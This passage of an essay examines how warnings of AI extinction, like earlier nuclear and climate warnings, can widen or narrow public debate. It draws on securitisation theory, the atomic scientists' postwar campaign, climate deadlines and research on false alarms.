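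An earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, supports the claim about pace with cases where adoption has lagged decades behind invention, partly for safety reasons. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. If adoption is generally this slow, people will have time to debate how to use AI and many chances to decide. But the sepsis tool was far less capable than the models of 2026, so it is weak evidence of how fast those models will spread. If Kapoor and colleagues are wrong about the pace, reform will come too late to affect the decision that worries Yudkowsky and Soares.

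Kapoor and colleagues also already have a future in mind. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of people obstructing progress. But someone may oppose those cars because she enjoys driving, or because her brother drives a taxi. She understands the safety figures but wants a different future, so proving that the cars are safe doesn't address her objection.

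In his encyclical on AI, Pope Leo XIV starts from a standard for judging technology. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers. The date suggests a comparison between AI and the factory, which societies debated for generations without supposing that it would kill everyone.

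The *Magnifica Humanitas* page from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, the Vatican department for social questions, presents human dignity as "the criterion to orient technical progress". This criterion applies however safe the machines are. If an employer used a perfectly obedient system to time its workers' every movement, a critic could object on grounds of dignity without claiming that anyone was in danger.

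Dignity doesn't settle every case. If a machine takes over a dangerous job, one believer may say that it respects the worker by sparing him, and another that it insults him by making him useless. But they would be arguing about what kind of life is good for people, which is the debate many advocates hope a warning will start. The pope addressed his invitation to "the human family" as well as to Catholics, asking people to listen to one another and to build a more fraternal society. The Church also has a place in nearly every town where people already meet each week, which most AI campaigns lack. That makes it a plausible carrier group in Beck's sense, if priests and congregations take up the subject.

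Neither approach offers anything as striking as a date for the end of the world, so both may struggle to get attention outside universities and churches. But both can include people who think warnings of extinction are nonsense, and neither requires anyone to give up those warnings. Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI, also signed the October 2025 call for a prohibition.

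## How the language of emergency can close a debate

Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Most people accept road deaths as a fact of life, yet since September 2001 governments have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and wars abroad. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) uses this contrast to explain the theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They studied how people come to see an issue as a matter of survival, rather than how dangerous it really is.

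Suppose a president announces on television that an AI system is about to seize the power grid, that the country may not survive, and that soldiers will occupy the laboratories tonight. The theory divides this event into five parts. The president is the speaker, who needs enough authority for people to listen. The AI system is the threat, and the country is the "referent object", the thing to be protected. The audience is whoever must accept the plan, perhaps the voters or perhaps only the generals. The exceptional measure is sending soldiers into private companies without a court order. Until the audience accepts both the danger and the measure, the president has made only a "securitising move", which can fail.

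Buzan and colleagues also distinguish three conditions an issue can be in: the public and the government may ignore it, argue about it and spend money on it under the usual rules, or accept it as a threat to survival, which "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game". Beck hoped that the expectation of catastrophe would make people question arrangements they had taken for granted. Securitisation theory predicts the opposite once people accept the threat, because anyone who keeps asking questions seems to be delaying an urgent response.

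Both predictions may hold for the same warning at different times. While people still dispute the danger, they have to give reasons, and some of those reasons will be about what sort of society they want. Once they agree on the danger, whoever gave the warning can ask them to stop talking and act. The AI extinction warnings of 2026 had not produced that agreement. The president called the danger a hoax, and the accord he signed was voluntary, which is far from an exceptional measure.

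The theory may exaggerate how completely agreement ends an argument. In 2020 most people accepted that COVID-19 was deadly, and governments closed schools and shops by decree, but people argued about masks and schools for the next two years. They lost the chance to influence decisions before governments made them. A debate can close even while people keep arguing, if their arguments no longer affect what the government does.

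### The atomic scientists' campaign

The physicists who warned the world about nuclear weapons after 1945 wanted a public debate and a radical collective choice. Niels Bohr had seen the need earlier. After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, he learned at Los Alamos how close the Americans were to a bomb. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), he immediately began thinking about the arms race that would follow once the Soviet Union had one too. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to begin negotiating with Stalin, but Roosevelt seems mainly to have concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

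After Hiroshima, many scientists from the bomb project campaigned for what they called international control. The most detailed version was the Acheson-Lilienthal plan of March 1946, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer largely drafted. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe the plan in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a new United Nations authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread those plants across several countries so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed. Countries could still run their own power stations, using fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for weapons. The scientists wrongly believed that this treatment was possible. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

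Governments had never accepted such an arrangement for any weapon, so the campaigners needed strong public demand, and they deliberately used fear to create it. The historian Paul Boyer collects the evidence for this in *Fallout* (1998). The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little" and to add some science. The chemist Harold Urey began a January 1946 magazine article, "I write this to frighten you." A 1947 *Reader's Digest* article imagined radioactive mist over New York and put the dead and missing at 389,101.

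The campaign's best-known publication was *One World or None* (1946), an inexpensive paperback of essays by scientists, generals and commentators. A reviewer in Time's *Science* column called it a "calm, hair-raising warning of swiftly approaching disaster". Einstein's essay said the only way out was a supranational organisation able to prevent any country from waging war. The book sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. Its title presents only two futures, one of them unthinkable, so a reader who fears a world government is left with no alternative to argue for.

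Some people who shared the scientists' aim objected at the time. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what countries might achieve by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that the more strident the campaigners became, the less people would listen. David Lilienthal, whose name was on the plan, said in 1947 that scaring everyone until they could not think would achieve nothing. By then, however, he chaired the Atomic Energy Commission and had his own reasons for wanting the public to feel optimistic about atomic energy.

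By then the plan had failed. President Truman had chosen the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch added swift punishment for violators, which no country could veto. He also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, while the Americans would give up their bombs only at the end. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium reserves and its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to go on with the game. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all countries destroy their bombs within three months of a treaty, which in 1946 meant the United States would disarm first. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and everyone understood this as a veto.

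### Whether the fear served the arms build-up

Boyer argues that the main effect of the fear campaign was probably to increase support for stockpiling bombs. The scientists had taught Americans how terrible the weapon was, expecting them to conclude that no country should have it, but many decided that their own country should have more of it than anyone else. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, the public overwhelmingly supported him.

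Eugene Rabinowitch, a campaigner who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, came to the same conclusion. He wrote in January 1951 that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated". They understood the power of the bomb but had not learned that negotiation offered the best escape from it. He thought scientists had tried to frighten people into rationality but had driven many to "abject fear or blind hatred".

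Research on fear appeals suggests why this could happen. Frightened people look for a response that seems likely to work. International control depended on Stalin's agreement, but the American government could build bombs without it. A frightened citizen might well have preferred the bombs even without hearing of the campaign, and the campaign gave those it reached more reason to be frightened.

The opinion polls that Zaidi and Dafoe report make it hard to say how much the campaign contributed. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans already opposed sharing the secret of the bomb with other countries, though 90 percent thought others would soon build one anyway. That was before *Life* printed its drawings of a ruined Manhattan and before Urey set out to frighten the public. The Soviet test of 1949 and the Korean War would have alarmed Americans even without the campaign. American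 generals also seem to have expected fear to work against them. One report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that it could be dangerous to impress the horrors of future wars on a democratic public while people in police states remained unaware of them. Boyer's account of how fear changed direction is plausible, but he cannot compare what happened with what would have happened if the scientists had spoken more calmly.

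Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan had more than enough other reasons to fail. Stalin was committed to building his own bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, who had negotiated for him, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and saw little reason to surrender it. News of Soviet spies in February 1946 made sharing anything look foolish. The scientists also spent much of that year fighting over a separate law on whether civilians or soldiers would run the American atomic programme. Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) puts more of the blame on the scientists' disagreements and disorganisation, but even a well-organised movement would have faced Stalin's commitment to a Soviet bomb.

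Fear helped the debate at first. Zaidi and Dafoe list the public's growing sense of danger among the reasons officials took such a radical plan seriously. For perhaps a year, Americans discussed whether a world body should own the most powerful technology in existence, but the discussion narrowed when they came to see the Soviet Union as the threat.

### Apocalypse and deadlines in climate politics

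The geographer Erik Swyngedouw argued in *Apocalypse Forever?* (2010) that apocalyptic talk about climate change hides political disagreement. It presents carbon dioxide as an outside enemy that threatens all of humanity equally, uniting people who have little in common. If everyone is on the same side, nobody has to say who caused the problem, who profits from it, or who should pay. Climate change then becomes a technical job for experts, who adjust carbon markets and install new equipment so that everything else can stay as it is. Swyngedouw thinks that politics consists of open conflict between different ideas of how to live, and that the threat of apocalypse makes such conflict look petty.

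For example, a minister can present a fuel tax as a way to save the planet, which sounds like something nobody could oppose. But a nurse who drives forty kilometres to a rural hospital will pay a larger share of her income than a banker who takes the metro. In November 2018, French drivers in yellow vests blocked roads over an increase in such a tax, and some said that the elite talked about the end of the world while they themselves worried about the end of the month. The government dropped the increase. The protests support Swyngedouw's complaint that the official language had left out a conflict, but they also suggest that the language didn't suppress the conflict for long.

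Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues objected to a particular kind of emergency talk in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019). The year before, the UN's climate panel had reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. Campaigners and politicians turned this into a warning that humanity had twelve years left to save the planet. Asayama and colleagues answered that the science contains no such cliff edge. Damage grows as the temperature rises, so action in 2031 would still be worth taking. They feared that a government up against a fixed deadline could use it to justify drastic measures, such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, and that other goals people care about would have to wait. They also asked the panel to challenge the deadline publicly. (A missed deadline costs trust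 as well, which is a separate problem.)

Their objection applies to claims that it will be too late after 2030, which imply to voters that certain arguments are no longer worth having. It doesn't apply to a law that requires a country to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, because such a law sets out what officials must do and lets voters check whether they did it.

Defenders of emergency language reply that ordinary politics has already been tried and has failed. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, and global emissions then rose for decades. Michael Albert argued in a 2022 article that climate politics may need to become extraordinary. Critical Legal Thinking cites him as an example of those who think the danger is serious enough to justify securitising it, because only then will governments mobilise the necessary resources. On this view, Swyngedouw and others compare emergency politics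 with an open debate that was never taking place.

Some campaigners combine alarm with a demand for more democracy. The British movement Extinction Rebellion wanted the government to declare an emergency and let a citizens' assembly of randomly chosen members of the public decide how to respond. In May 2019 the House of Commons declared a climate emergency, and within weeks six of its committees had commissioned such an assembly. Its 108 members met over six weekends in 2020 and discussed flying, diets, home heating and who should bear the costs, the same disagreements that Swyngedouw expected apocalyptic language to hide.

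The assembly is good evidence that alarm and deliberation can go together, but its role was limited. Parliament had already chosen 2050 as the date for net zero, so the members could advise on how to meet that date but not on whether it was right, and ministers were free to ignore them. The declaration of emergency gave the government no new powers, so it did not amount to securitisation by the standards of Buzan and colleagues. The example shows that people can use the word "emergency" without closing a debate, but it leaves open what would have happened if the government had acted on the declaration.

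### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

American writing about AI mixes several ways of describing danger. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) tried to separate them in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*. They took 25 texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and news media, marked each passage with codes such as "adversary" or "regulation", and counted how often the codes appeared together.

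They distinguish threat language, risk language and ordinary politics. Imagine that legislators are discussing an AI model that could help someone design a virus. In threat language, an enemy is about to use it against the country, so the government must act at once and in secret. In risk language, the model creates conditions in which harm could happen, so its developers should test it, build in a margin of safety and monitor it. In ordinary politics, legislators treat the model like any other issue, weighing the danger of a virus against the possibility of a vaccine and the cost of inspections.

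Two government documents show the contrast. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codes and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the difference comes partly from the two institutions' jobs and perhaps partly from the party in power, but they say they have too few texts to settle the second point.

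They prefer risk language to threat language because it allows for dangers that need permanent management and doesn't require an enemy, and they hope that AI will eventually become a matter for ordinary politics. Ordinary politics could already handle many proposals. Biden's order made developers of the largest models report their training and test results to the government, which is roughly what drug companies and aircraft makers already do. People would probably have to accept that AI threatens survival before they would agree to register and control every powerful AI system.

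Their classification of the 2023 extinction statement as threat language is open to question. They base it on the statement's mention of extinction, its urgency and its comparison of AI with nuclear war. But its only demand is that reducing the risk be "a global priority", and it also compares AI with pandemics, which countries manage in normal years through vaccines and laboratory rules. It contains no proposal for measures that are secret or outside the law. A text can describe an extreme danger and leave the response open, and counting its words will not show what kind of response readers have in mind. An analysis of texts also cannot show whether any audience accepted them, and audience acceptance is the part of the theory that matters most for public debate.

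Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that risk language has dangers too. A risk never quite ends the way a threat can, so the officials who manage it may keep gaining powers little by little. People may also get used to feeling unsafe. Opponents of a declared emergency can demand that the government end it, but it is harder to know what to demand once surveillance has become routine.

### How a danger to humanity becomes a threat from a rival

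The atomic scientists' change follows from a short argument. A technology is powerful enough to destroy everyone, and no world authority exists to stop other countries from building it. Whoever gets it first will therefore dominate or destroy the rest, so our side had better be first. Campaigners themselves make the opening claim, and the more strongly they make it, the more urgent the conclusion sounds.

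Even committed internationalists have followed this reasoning. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leader of the movement for nuclear disarmament, called for the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of a plan for world peace. A listener at one of his speeches, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, remembered him going further. Russell, the listener recalled, predicted a war infinitely worse than the two he had lived through and said that the only way to prevent it was to attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. Historians still argue about how seriously he meant it.

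Buzan and Wæver suggested in a later article that nations hold people's loyalty better than humanity does because a nation has outsiders to define itself against. The political scientist Nathan Sears, on whom Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rely, concluded in 2023 that rivalry between great powers was the main reason past attempts to treat global dangers as threats to all of humanity had failed. Such attempts also face a practical obstacle, because humanity has no equivalent of a country's defence ministry, with its budget and list of enemies.

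Some influential texts on AI made a rival country their main concern from the start. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner presented the "free world" as what needed protecting and China as a main source of danger. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as humans.

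| Warning | Threat | What needs protecting | Exceptional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic scientists, 1945–47 | The bomb, whoever has it | Humanity | A world authority that owns uranium mines and dangerous plants |
| Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, 1950 | The Soviet bomb | The United States | A much more powerful bomb |
| AI extinction statement, 2023 | AI, whoever builds it | Humanity | None named |
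| US-China Commission, 2024 | China winning the race | The United States | A new Manhattan Project for AI |

The extinction warnings probably did not start the race with China, because the National Security Commission was already writing about China in 2019, more than three years before the pause letter. The warnings may have strengthened the rivalry by persuading officials that the prize was enormous, but none of the 25 texts can show that they did.

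A government that built atomic bombs controlled them, so it had some reason to want more of them than its rival had. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody would control a superintelligent AI, and the people of the country that won the race would die along with their rivals. A warning that stresses loss of control therefore gives a government less reason to race than one that stresses power. But listeners can accept that AI is powerful without accepting that it will escape, as President Trump, who wants to win the race, evidently does.

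A government's fears for its own country can also make other countries safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that a government afraid of terrorists with engineered viruses might order AI companies to limit what their models reveal about biology, which would protect people abroad too. Making companies guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps the models from criminals. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to stop its adversaries from acquiring them, and an international convention followed. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the most important factors are how a government describes the danger and what it then does. Other governments have reason to share its fear of an accident or a virus, but if it fears that a rival will succeed, the two can't both be reassured, and in the worst case one of them might attack the other's data centres.

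### Who speaks for humanity

A campaigner who keeps the focus on humanity avoids the race but faces another difficulty, because humanity can't say what it wants. In 2020, Sears used securitisation theory to propose a policy of "existential security". He would make humanity the thing to be protected and ask which exceptional measures its survival required. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, admire the attempt but fear that whoever defines humanity's interests and chooses the measures will hold great power. They expect that in practice this would be a security elite from countries that are already strong. They add that governments have often used violence in the name of humanity or civilisation, sometimes against people they did not count as fully part of it.

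Hobson and Corry also warn against treating distant risks as if they were immediate threats. An approaching army justifies emergency powers until it leaves. If the mere possibility that somebody will one day build a dangerous machine justifies the same powers, the emergency has no end and covers nearly everyone. Their example is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which considers the possibility of a technology so destructive and easy to make that only constant surveillance of the whole population could prevent disaster. Bostrom wrote more conditionally than they suggest, about what would be needed if the world turned out to be vulnerable in that way. But a government that wanted such surveillance could quote him without the condition.

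In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that a small, unrepresentative group of researchers had built the study of existential risk around its own view of a good future, often one with advanced technology and vast numbers of people. Since the definition of existential risk includes the loss of a desirable future, those researchers were in effect deciding what everyone should desire. As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp proposed including people with different values in the field, separating the study of extinction from theories about humanity's ideal future, and giving the public a say in which risks to take and which precautions to accept.

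Separating the two subjects would help a listener who cares about survival and has no interest in colonising space. People would still have to make value judgements about how much freedom or wealth to give up for a given reduction in risk. Wide participation also takes time, and an assembly that needed a year to recruit its members would be no use if experts discovered that a disaster was a month away.

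The sharpest criticism of both enthusiastic and catastrophist talk about AI concerns how it treats time. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) read 31 texts about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist and the rest as critical of both or mixed. They found that enthusiasts and catastrophists alike describe AI as arriving fast and moving in one direction. If only one future is possible and it is nearly here, citizens have no alternatives to choose from and no time to choose, so the decision goes to whoever seems best able to respond quickly, usually the companies and a few officials.

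Garibay-Petersen and colleagues support this partly by arguing that AI was progressing more slowly than people claimed. That argument is now dated, because they cite GPT-4's failures at arithmetic and unfamiliar programming problems, and we can infer little from those about the models of 2026. But their political argument doesn't depend on it. Democratic procedures are slow whether or not the hurry is justified, and if AI is advancing fast, that slowness is a bigger problem than they thought.

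They also pass over a difference between the two camps. Yudkowsky, one of the catastrophists they quote, says that everyone will die "if we go ahead on this". He is nearly certain of what would happen if people went ahead, and he wants them not to. An executive who says that superintelligence will arrive within a few years whatever anyone does is certain that people will go ahead. Both may be overconfident, but only the executive's claim leaves the public without a choice. Yudkowsky's claim narrows the debate differently, since anyone who accepts it can hardly go on discussing how much risk the benefits would justify.

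### When threat talk opens a debate and when it closes one

Fear of nuclear weapons did eventually produce a treaty, as Boyer describes in the same book in which he criticises the scientists' campaign. In the 1950s journalists reported that fallout from hydrogen-bomb tests was drifting around the world and that radioactive strontium had been found in milk and in babies' teeth. Federal officials played down the danger, but activist groups turned the alarm into political pressure, which in Boyer's view was crucial to the test ban treaty of 1963. The campaign had advantages that the scientists of 1946 lacked. The danger came from both Soviet and American tests, and the remedy was limited enough that a parent could understand it without trusting a world government. Neither country had to give up any bombs, which made the treaty easier to sign but also allowed the arms race to continue underground.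 Public interest in nuclear weapons declined afterwards.

A remedy can also end a debate by making it seem unnecessary. In the early 1980s a large American movement called for a freeze on testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, and its speakers frightened audiences much as Urey had. In a speech in March 1983, President Reagan accepted the public's fear and proposed a technical remedy, a shield in space that would destroy incoming missiles. Boyer thinks the speech undercut the freeze campaign, though the easing of the Cold War later in the decade also calmed people. An AI company that responds to talk of extinction by promising a safer model makes a similar offer. The promise may be sincere, but people who accept it have less reason to ask whether the company should be building such models at all.

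Campaigners who want a debate have to describe the danger without making one country or company the villain, and propose a response that ordinary people can examine and, if they choose, reject. This is hard, because an enemy and a simple solution both make a message more persuasive. This approach also doesn't help much when the danger does come from a hostile state, or when only specialists can judge whether a remedy works.

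Urgency is harder to avoid, since some dangers are urgent. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote the literary scholar Elaine Scarry on the assumption that people in an emergency can either think or act. Scarry wrote *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011) to reject that assumption. In one of her examples, cardiopulmonary resuscitation, a bystander can restart a stranger's circulation in seconds because other people worked out the steps in advance and taught them to her. A legislature could treat AI the same way. Before any incident, it could debate which kinds of incident would justify shutting down a system, who could give the order, and which court or committee would review it. Officials could then act within minutes on rules the public had already debated. The method works only for emergencies that somebody has foreseen, and legislators are seldom eager to plan for a disaster that voters don't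 yet rank among their concerns.

Emergency powers also need an expiry date. Britain's Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, but it limited most of the temporary powers to two years and required a vote every six months on whether to keep them. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that powers will lapse. The US Congress set one for many of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made most of those powers permanent in 2006. But it does force legislators to debate the powers again in public, after the initial fear has passed.

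Emergency powers usually leave people less time to think, but a temporary halt to AI development would slow events down and give them more. Amodei has cited public deliberation as one reason for wanting extra time. A halt would open a debate only if governments used the time for one. A government that wanted the public to choose would have to set up an assembly, hearings or a referendum before the halt began, and say in advance what would happen if people voted to resume development.

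## How failed or exaggerated warnings cost credibility

Most sensible warnings about rare disasters turn out to be false alarms. This follows from the cost-loss rule, which weather forecasters use to decide when a precaution is worthwhile. If a precaution costs C and would avoid a loss of L from a disaster with probability p, people who do nothing lose p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/L.

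If a disaster would cost 50 times as much as the precaution against it, the precaution is worth taking once the chance of disaster reaches 1 in 50, or 2 percent. If a forecaster warns at that level and judges the risk correctly, about 49 of every 50 warnings will be false alarms, even though all of them were justified.

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) apply the rule to Aesop's fable. They suppose that six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, and that a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each. That makes C $60 and L $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 percent. As many as nine in ten of his shouts could then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three.

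The rule works only if people keep responding, so Roulston and Smith also calculated when to warn an audience that loses patience. Their simplest version assumes that the precaution is very cheap, that forecasts of every probability are equally common, and that a forecaster who warns only above 40 percent gets a response from 40 percent of people. The best threshold is then about 58 percent, close to the 60 percent that Britain's Met Office used for early warnings of severe weather. But a higher threshold helps less with rare events, because forecasters are seldom that sure of them. When Roulston and Smith made high probabilities scarce and the audience very impatient, raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5 percent.

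Many false alarms can be worth accepting to avoid missing one volcanic eruption. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) used old seismic data to test what a computer model would have forecast before past eruptions. For Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, they assumed that a false alarm costs $0.5 million and that one in five missed eruptions causes a $20 million catastrophe. A missed eruption then costs $4 million on average, as much as eight false alarms. For Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimated that acting on the forecasts could have cut losses by about 90 percent, even with 40 false alarms. This estimate assumes that hikers would still have obeyed trail closures after 40 unnecessary ones, and Ardid and colleagues accept that frequent alerts are worthwhile only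 if the authorities can keep the public's trust.

The rule gives strange answers when applied to extinction. Someone who treats the loss as infinite gets a threshold of zero and must take precautions against any risk, however far-fetched. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* and object that it ends reasoned debate. An advocate can avoid the problem by treating extinction as a very large but finite loss and admitting that precautions may cause large losses too. A long halt to AI could delay medicines, for instance. But the threshold then depends on how people weigh these losses, and they won't all arrive at the same one.

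### What a failed warning tells an audience

Audiences usually can't check a forecaster's calculations, so they have to judge the forecaster by results. Bayes' rule describes how much a result should change their minds.

Suppose 200 sources each warn of a disaster by a certain date. A hundred are careful, and half of their warnings come true. The other hundred are alarmist, and 5 percent of their warnings come true. When the date passes, 50 careful sources and 95 alarmist ones have been wrong. A listener who knows only that a source's warning failed should lower the estimated chance that the source is careful from 50 percent to 50 in 145, or about 34 percent. A second failure lowers it to about 22 percent.

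Now suppose both kinds of source warn of much less likely events. A careful source's warnings come true 10 percent of the time, and an alarmist's 1 percent. At least 90 percent of either source's warnings will fail, so one failed warning is only weak evidence of which kind of source gave it.

| What the listener has seen | Chance the source is careful, if the rates are 50% and 5% | Chance the source is careful, if the rates are 10% and 1% |
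|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% |
| One non-event | 34% | 48% |
| Two non-events | 22% | 45% |
| Seven non-events | 1% | 34% |
| One disaster, as warned | 91% | 91% |

One failed prediction reduces trust in a source that makes confident, dated claims as much as seven non-events reduce trust in a source that warns of a 10 percent risk. If the event happens, trust in both sources rises equally, because in both cases a careful source is ten times as likely as an alarmist to be right. So a speaker who changes "there is a one-in-ten chance" to "this will probably happen by 2030" risks losing much more trust for the same possible gain.

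A drawback of modest warnings is that exaggeration in them is hard to detect. A source that states a 10 percent risk when the evidence supports 1 percent overstates the danger tenfold, but in this model a listener would need about thirty non-events to become 95 percent sure that the source had exaggerated.

The model assumes that listeners know how often each kind of source is right and that they start with an open mind. Someone who began 90 percent sure that a source was careful would still be 83 percent sure after one of its dated warnings failed, while someone who began at 10 percent would drop to about 6 percent. Admirers and opponents can therefore reason correctly and still disagree. The model also treats each failure as separate evidence. Two warnings that AI will cause a disaster by 2030 might fail for the same reason, such as slow progress in robotics, and the second failure would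 add little evidence. Finally, the model assumes that nobody prevented the disaster.

### False alarms about tornadoes and icy roads

Real audiences don't keep such careful track of failed warnings. Researchers have studied false alarms most closely with weather warnings. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that for years these studies mostly found no "cry wolf" effect. People who had evacuated for a hurricane that missed them seemed willing to evacuate again.

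Tornado warnings gave a different result. In the five years before that study, 74 percent of US tornado warnings were false alarms, with no tornado touching down in the warned area during the warning. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 in places with different false-alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in a place's false-alarm ratio, roughly the typical gap between one place and the average, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent. Longer notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, so they doubted that the weather service could reduce casualties by catching more tornadoes if that meant more false alarms.

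*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) used a large regional survey to study what people were thinking, which casualty figures don't show. People who thought the warning system made many errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. An earlier conference paper by Ripberger and colleagues used responses from 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions. But the respondents were reacting to a hypothetical warning, and people may not act in a storm as they say they would in a questionnaire.

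Trainor and colleagues instead asked people what they had done during a real warning in the previous month. People were less likely to take shelter where the official false-alarm ratio was higher, yet they didn't seem to notice the false alarms. About 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most areas more than half of the warnings were false. The official ratio also did not predict people's ratings once other factors were taken into account. Perhaps people learn from false alarms without keeping count of them. Or the places with more false alarms may differ in some way the survey missed, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution for that sort of reason.

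An experiment can rule out differences between places. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) reports that the 354 participants paid $1,000 to salt and $5,000 if an unsalted road froze, so by the cost-loss rule they should have salted whenever the chance of frost was above 20 percent. A computer aid that followed this rule recommended salting 45 times, of which 29, or 64 percent, were false alarms. A more cautious aid gave 38 false alarms in 56 recommendations, or 68 percent. Students who used the more cautious aid followed its advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions than those who used the first.

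The effect was moderate, and reducing false alarms slightly below the 64 percent level made no significant difference. Telling students the probability of frost helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Roulston and Smith had recommended this on theoretical grounds, because a published probability lets people with different costs choose their own thresholds. It may also change what counts as a failure, since a 30 percent forecast isn't wrong just because no frost comes.

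Carnation, a town below a dam in Washington State, shows how false alarms can cost a warning system its credibility. A crew working on the system accidentally set off the dam siren, which sounded for more than 40 minutes. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, published in Nautilus, describes a resident who now says she would wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Nautilus reports that seven more false alarms followed over four years. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that nobody had joined him.

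All these warnings concern dangers that people can see resolved within hours or days, and they often come from a source people hear many times. Warnings about the end of civilisation are less frequent, come from many speakers, and concern dates years away. The research supports the view that false alarms make people respond less to later warnings, and that stating how likely the harm is partly prevents this. We can't tell from this research how large the effect would be for warnings about AI.

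### Famine, smoke and the climate

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) studied warnings closer to the AI case. They collected 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe made since about 1970, and the predicted dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and scientists mentioned uncertainty much more often than others did. The public is therefore more likely to see confident forecasts, which often come from people who know less, and to remember them when nothing happens.

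The twelve-year slogan that campaigners drew from the UN climate panel's report shows how a warning can lose its conditions. The American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, quoted in Future Earth's *What Is To Be Done about Doomsday?* (2019), said the world was "gonna end in 12 years" if nobody dealt with climate change. She later said that nobody should have taken this literally. But the slogan discouraged debate and gave opponents a date to wait for. In 2031, many people may conclude that climate scientists were wrong, even if the world has missed the 1.5°C target as the scientists feared.

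The biologist Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine is probably the best-known failed warning of this kind. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that "hundreds of millions of people" would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere that decade, but the total was in the low millions. Meanwhile, farmers were planting new varieties of wheat and rice that yielded far more. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

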